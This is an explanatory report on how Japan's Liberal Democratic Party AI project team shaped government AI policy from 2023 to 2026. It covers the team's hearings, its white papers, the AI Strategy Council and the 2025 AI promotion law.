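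No trade union, consumer organisation, teacher, artist or publisher spoke at the seven hearings. Yet the team expected AI to push some workers into other jobs, and it asked for guidance for schools on pupils' use of language models and for copyright guidelines that would help Japan's content industry grow. A company that makes an image generator spoke, but nobody whose pictures might be used to train such a system did. Akamatsu, a former manga artist and one of the team's officers, could present creators' views, but he did not represent a creators' organisation. The government's AI Strategy Council represented creators slightly better, since one of its eight members, Yohei Sadoshima, ran an agency for them.

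The team had good reason to hurry. The G7's digital ministers were to meet in Japan on 29 and 30 April, and a few weeks of wider consultation could have made the white paper too late for that meeting. Most unions and consumer groups had probably not worked out a position on ChatGPT by February, and they would have other chances to object because a party proposal is not binding.

But officials tend to take up the questions that early proposals raise, and people who arrive later have to argue within those limits. Hearing a wider range of groups would also have taken little time. The team was holding about one session a week, and an illustrators' association and a union could have shared one more.

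In the 33 sessions that followed, the team heard from Panasonic, four banks and insurers, and a town hall, but still not from a union, a consumer organisation or a creators' association. Lack of time cannot explain this omission either. The team came closest to hearing from such groups on 13 March 2024, when the Agency for Cultural Affairs and the privacy regulator briefed it on rights and personal information in AI data.

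## What did the team produce, and what did the government do with it?

The AI project team marked the cover of its 30 March draft "strictly confidential", but the text soon became public. Sanbe's law firm listed the draft among its lawyers' publications under the same date and directed readers to the full text. The team's final summary is no longer labelled a draft and has 13 April in its file name. The Policy Research Council probably approved the paper around then, although the surviving copy of Taira's post announcing the approval is undated.

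On 9 May the AI and web3 teams gave their white papers to Prime Minister Kishida at his office. Officials could have read the AI paper up to 40 days before this formal handover. The LDP reported the handover on its website on 11 May, and nishio's notes include a machine translation of the item.

### The white paper's argument on regulation

The paper has five chapters. In the first, the team called for a new national strategy and a body to direct AI policy across the ministries. The second covers Japan's capacity to develop AI, mainly its computing power and data. The third and fourth cover the use of AI by government and by companies. In the fifth, the team proposed a new approach to regulation.

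The fifth chapter departed furthest from existing policy, which relied mostly on voluntary guidelines. The team warned that the disadvantages of having different rules from Europe and the United States would come to outweigh the benefits. A Japanese company that sells AI in Europe, for example, has to meet European rules whatever Japan requires, so looser rules at home help it little. In its summary, the team wrote that it was time to reconsider how far Japan's approach should differ from Western regulation.

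The team asked the government to consider binding rules on serious human rights abuses, national security and interference in democratic processes, but did not propose a general AI law on the European model. Voluntary guidelines are a poor defence in these areas because the people causing the harm may intend it and have no wish to comply.

The weak point was the idea that the West had a single approach. A year later, the team's 2024 white paper described the European Union as moving towards comprehensive legislation, while the United States combined voluntary commitments by companies with existing law. By May 2026 the United States was speeding up deregulation, according to *AI White Paper 2.0* by the party's AI and web3 subcommittee, and Japan could no longer move closer to either the United States or the European Union without moving away from the other.

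### Two new government bodies

The government's AI Strategy Team, a group of officials headed by Hideki Murai, an LDP legislator who was then a special adviser to Kishida, first met on 24 April 2023. The draft might have prompted the meeting, since it had existed for more than three weeks and Murai belonged to the same party. The handover could not have, because it took place fifteen days after the meeting.

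But the white paper does not appear in the minutes, and judging by the agenda, officials seem to have met for more immediate reasons. In 25 minutes, they settled how ministries should handle ChatGPT under existing security rules, compared the uses they had found for it, and heard about preparations for the G7 digital ministers' meeting five days later.

Kishida announced the second body, the AI Strategy Council, on 9 May, the day he received the white paper. According to Jiji Press, he made the announcement at a meeting with six people in their thirties and forties, most of them from AI businesses, and told them that much depended on whether the government could keep up with the field. The government must have begun planning the Council before that day, although the timing makes the announcement look like a reply to the party. The Council met on the morning of 11 May, with eight experts already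 appointed and a paper on the main issues ready for them.

Kishida's instructions to the Council are better evidence of how he responded to the white paper. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the Council's first meeting, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record that he wanted the Council's work reflected in the government's innovation strategy and its annual economic policy. The team had complained about much the same arrangement in March.

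The Council's members wrote its first paper on AI issues, dated 26 May, as experts and offered it to officials for reference, so it did not fill the gap. The Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) and *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) show that AI was still one part of the innovation strategy when the Council met in May 2024 and June 2025. The team had quickly got a body to direct AI policy, but it waited more than two years for the national strategy in its paper's subtitle, until a 2025 law required the government to write a basic plan for AI.

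### Had the government carried out most of the proposals?

In its April 2024 white paper, the team wrote that most of its 2023 proposals had been realised. A chart in the paper uses the more cautious phrase "realised or under way", which fits the evidence better.

| What the team asked for in 2023 | What the government did |
|---|---|
| A new strategy and a body to direct policy | Set up the AI Strategy Team (24 April 2023) and the AI Strategy Council (11 May 2023), but wrote no separate strategy until after the 2025 law |
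| Shared computing power | Promised on 11 May 2023 to expand a public AI computing service, and had opened a support programme for language models by June 2024 |
| Immediate pilot projects in ministries | Discussed uses and security rules on 24 April 2023, and presented revised rules in September |
| Guidance for schools on language models | Issued provisional guidance in July 2023 |
| Consideration of binding law for three serious risks | Published voluntary guidelines in April 2024 and passed a law to promote AI in May 2025 |

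The government may have had other reasons for doing what the team requested. At the Council's first meeting, economy minister Yasutoshi Nishimura promised to expand ABCI, the public computing service that the team had cited as an example. The money would come from the previous year's supplementary budget, which the Diet had passed before the team held its first hearing. The team therefore did not secure the money, though it may have helped steer it towards language models.

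Nishimura was also keener than the team on building models in Japan. The team had stressed using foreign platforms, but he told the Council that Japan needed to develop its own large language models and that several companies wanted to do so. By June 2024, developers of such models could reserve 40 to 80 of ABCI's nodes, or linked computers, for up to 60 days, according to the education and science ministry (MEXT, 2024).

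When the Council first met, two days after the handover, the education ministry was already consulting experts on guidance for schools. It had reason to act even without an LDP position on ChatGPT, because pupils could use it.

The team had partial success with the government's own use of AI. The Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) lists revised rules on using ChatGPT at work among the papers for the Council's September meeting. Ministries were trying the technology by then, as the team had wanted. Yet in April 2024 the team was still asking for a guideline on how to use AI with confidential information.

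The team's claim to credit is weakest for the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 agreed on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The team listed the process among the results that showed its foresight. But Japan would have chaired the G7 in 2023 without the team, and the G7 would have discussed ChatGPT whichever country held the chair. At the end of April, more than a week before Kishida received the white paper, the G7's digital ministers agreed to create a forum on generative AI. The leaders then called for the Hiroshima process at their summit on 19–21 May.

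A better example of the team's influence is the urgent proposal it made to the government in December 2023. The government launched Japan's AI Safety Institute the following February, and the team wrote that the government had acted in line with its proposal. Britain and the United States had announced similar institutes in November, so Japanese officials would have known about such bodies without the team. But the government acted soon after the proposal and created a specific new institution, whereas much of the 2023 white paper asked for more of what ministries already favoured.

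### People on both sides

Three of the Council's eight members had taken part in the team's work. Matsuo, who chaired the Council, and Kitano had spoken at hearings, and Okada had been in the working group.

The minutes of the Council's first meeting suggest which ideas they brought with them. The minutes don't name the speakers, but the comments appear to follow the order of the membership list, with Matsuo last. The second set, which would be Okada's if that order holds, includes an argument that reasonable binding rules can help companies by making the law more predictable. The speaker also named the white paper's three risks in the order the paper gives them. The set that would be Kitano's includes the comparison with the internal combustion engine that he had made to the team in March.

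This is the most direct trace of the team's work inside the government, but it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Okada may have put the three risks into the white paper himself and then repeated his own view at the Council. The experts also disagreed. The speaker standing in for Kitano reported that a recent international meeting had discussed responsible development as an alternative to binding regulation, and another member wanted to use soft law wherever possible. Matsuo was advising the government before the team existed, and the organizers of any AI panel would probably have wanted him.

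Okada remained on the Council and attended its meeting in June 2025. Kitano is not on the attendance lists for the September 2023, May 2024 and June 2025 meetings. Shinichi Yamaguchi, another of the eight Council members, briefed the party's team on disinformation in June 2023.

Some of the team's officers later held government posts, and by May 2025 it was difficult to describe the party as persuading the government from outside. Shin Tsuchida, a deputy in Shiozaki's secretariat, attended the Council's May 2024 meeting as parliamentary secretary for digital affairs. Hideto Kawasaki, another deputy, attended in June 2025 as parliamentary secretary for internal affairs. The Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) records that in May 2025 the digital headquarters took its yearly recommendations to Taira, who was then Minister for Digital Transformation.

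### "It almost becomes national policy"

At the Tech for Impact Summit in Tokyo on 26 April 2026, Taira said, "When I create a PT [project team], it almost becomes national policy." The quotation comes from a press release by the event's organiser, which PR Times carried in English translation as *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026). The English wording could mean that his teams' proposals nearly always become policy, or that they become something close to it.

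Taira advised investors and company founders to read the party's papers before the government's strategy came out. He said that legislators introduce ideas in February and March each year, and that the government's growth strategy follows the party's by two or three weeks. The AI team kept roughly to this timetable in 2023. Taira had an obvious interest in making the party's papers sound important, but his advice is sensible if the calendar works as he described.

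The party's AI proposals of 2026 followed the same calendar. In April, Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, citing Kyodo News, reported a plan to spend 1 trillion yen over five years on AI for science and technology and to train more than 3,000 experts. The subcommittee finished *AI White Paper 2.0* on 19 May. Two days later, the digital headquarters gave the digital minister its wider recommendations, which also covered AI, according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026"* (2026).

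On 10 July the government agreed on a draft of its second AI basic plan. In remarks published by the prime minister's office, Sanae Takaichi, by then prime minister, stressed "vertical AI" built for particular industries, "physical AI" such as robots, and an "AI transformation" of society. The subcommittee's white paper had used all three terms prominently seven weeks earlier, but her remarks did not mention a trillion yen for science.

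The resemblance is close, but some of the party's ideas had come from the ministries. In *AI White Paper 2.0*, the subcommittee asked the economy ministry to develop a foundation model for robots under a project that already had 387.3 billion yen in the 2026 budget. It also cited a government robotics strategy from March. Ministries usually agree to continue their own programmes, so requests of this kind partly explain Taira's success rate.

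National policy can also take a long time to change what people do. More than three years after the party created the project team, a Nihon Jiji Shimbun article on the government's expert panel on AI strategy, *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), put the adoption rate of generative AI at 8.9 percent in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4 percent in logistics and transport.

### From a draft bill to the AI law

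The team wanted binding rules, which went against the government's practice of issuing guidelines, so they are a harder test of the team's influence. The government continued with guidelines. It showed the Council an outline of new ones for businesses in September 2023 and, according to Ichikawa's timeline, published the first version in April 2024.

Meanwhile, Okada, Tonomura and other volunteers from the team's working group had written the bill they showed the team in February 2024. The bill, provisionally titled the "Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI", would have let the government designate the developers of especially powerful models. Those developers would have had to test their systems for safety and report to the government, with penalties for violations.

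The team took up the idea in its 2024 white paper. It asked for the minimum necessary legal framework for AI models with extremely large risks, and left the government to decide which models to cover and what duties to impose. In its first white paper, in 2023, the team had focused on three kinds of harm, whatever system caused them, rather than on a class of powerful models. A law limited to powerful models is easier to enforce because few companies build them, but it would miss a smaller system used to manipulate an election.

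Six weeks later the Council discussed a paper on how Japan should regulate AI. It produced an interim report in February 2025, and the government based a bill on that report. The Diet passed the bill on 28 May 2025 as the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies.

The law is mainly meant to promote AI, and it gives most of the duties to the government. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the basic plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with the government, which can investigate serious cases and give advice, but the law contains no fines for those that refuse. The volunteers' bill would have placed enforceable duties on a few developers.

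The party nevertheless counts the law as its own achievement. In *AI White Paper 2.0*, the subcommittee wrote that the act fulfilled its proposal for a comprehensive legal framework. The party did ask for legislation before the government was ready to propose any, and it probably helped make an AI law a normal subject for discussion. But the act lacks the binding duties for the most powerful models that the working group's volunteers considered necessary.

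In July 2026 Takaichi promised to review the law so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI, and to strengthen the AI Safety Institute. She mentioned the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, a danger that had grown a good deal since the volunteers wrote their draft. On 22 October, according to the prime minister's office, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, a vice-chair of the 2023 team, to proceed with both tasks. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in November that a working group of the government's expert panel would discuss amendments.
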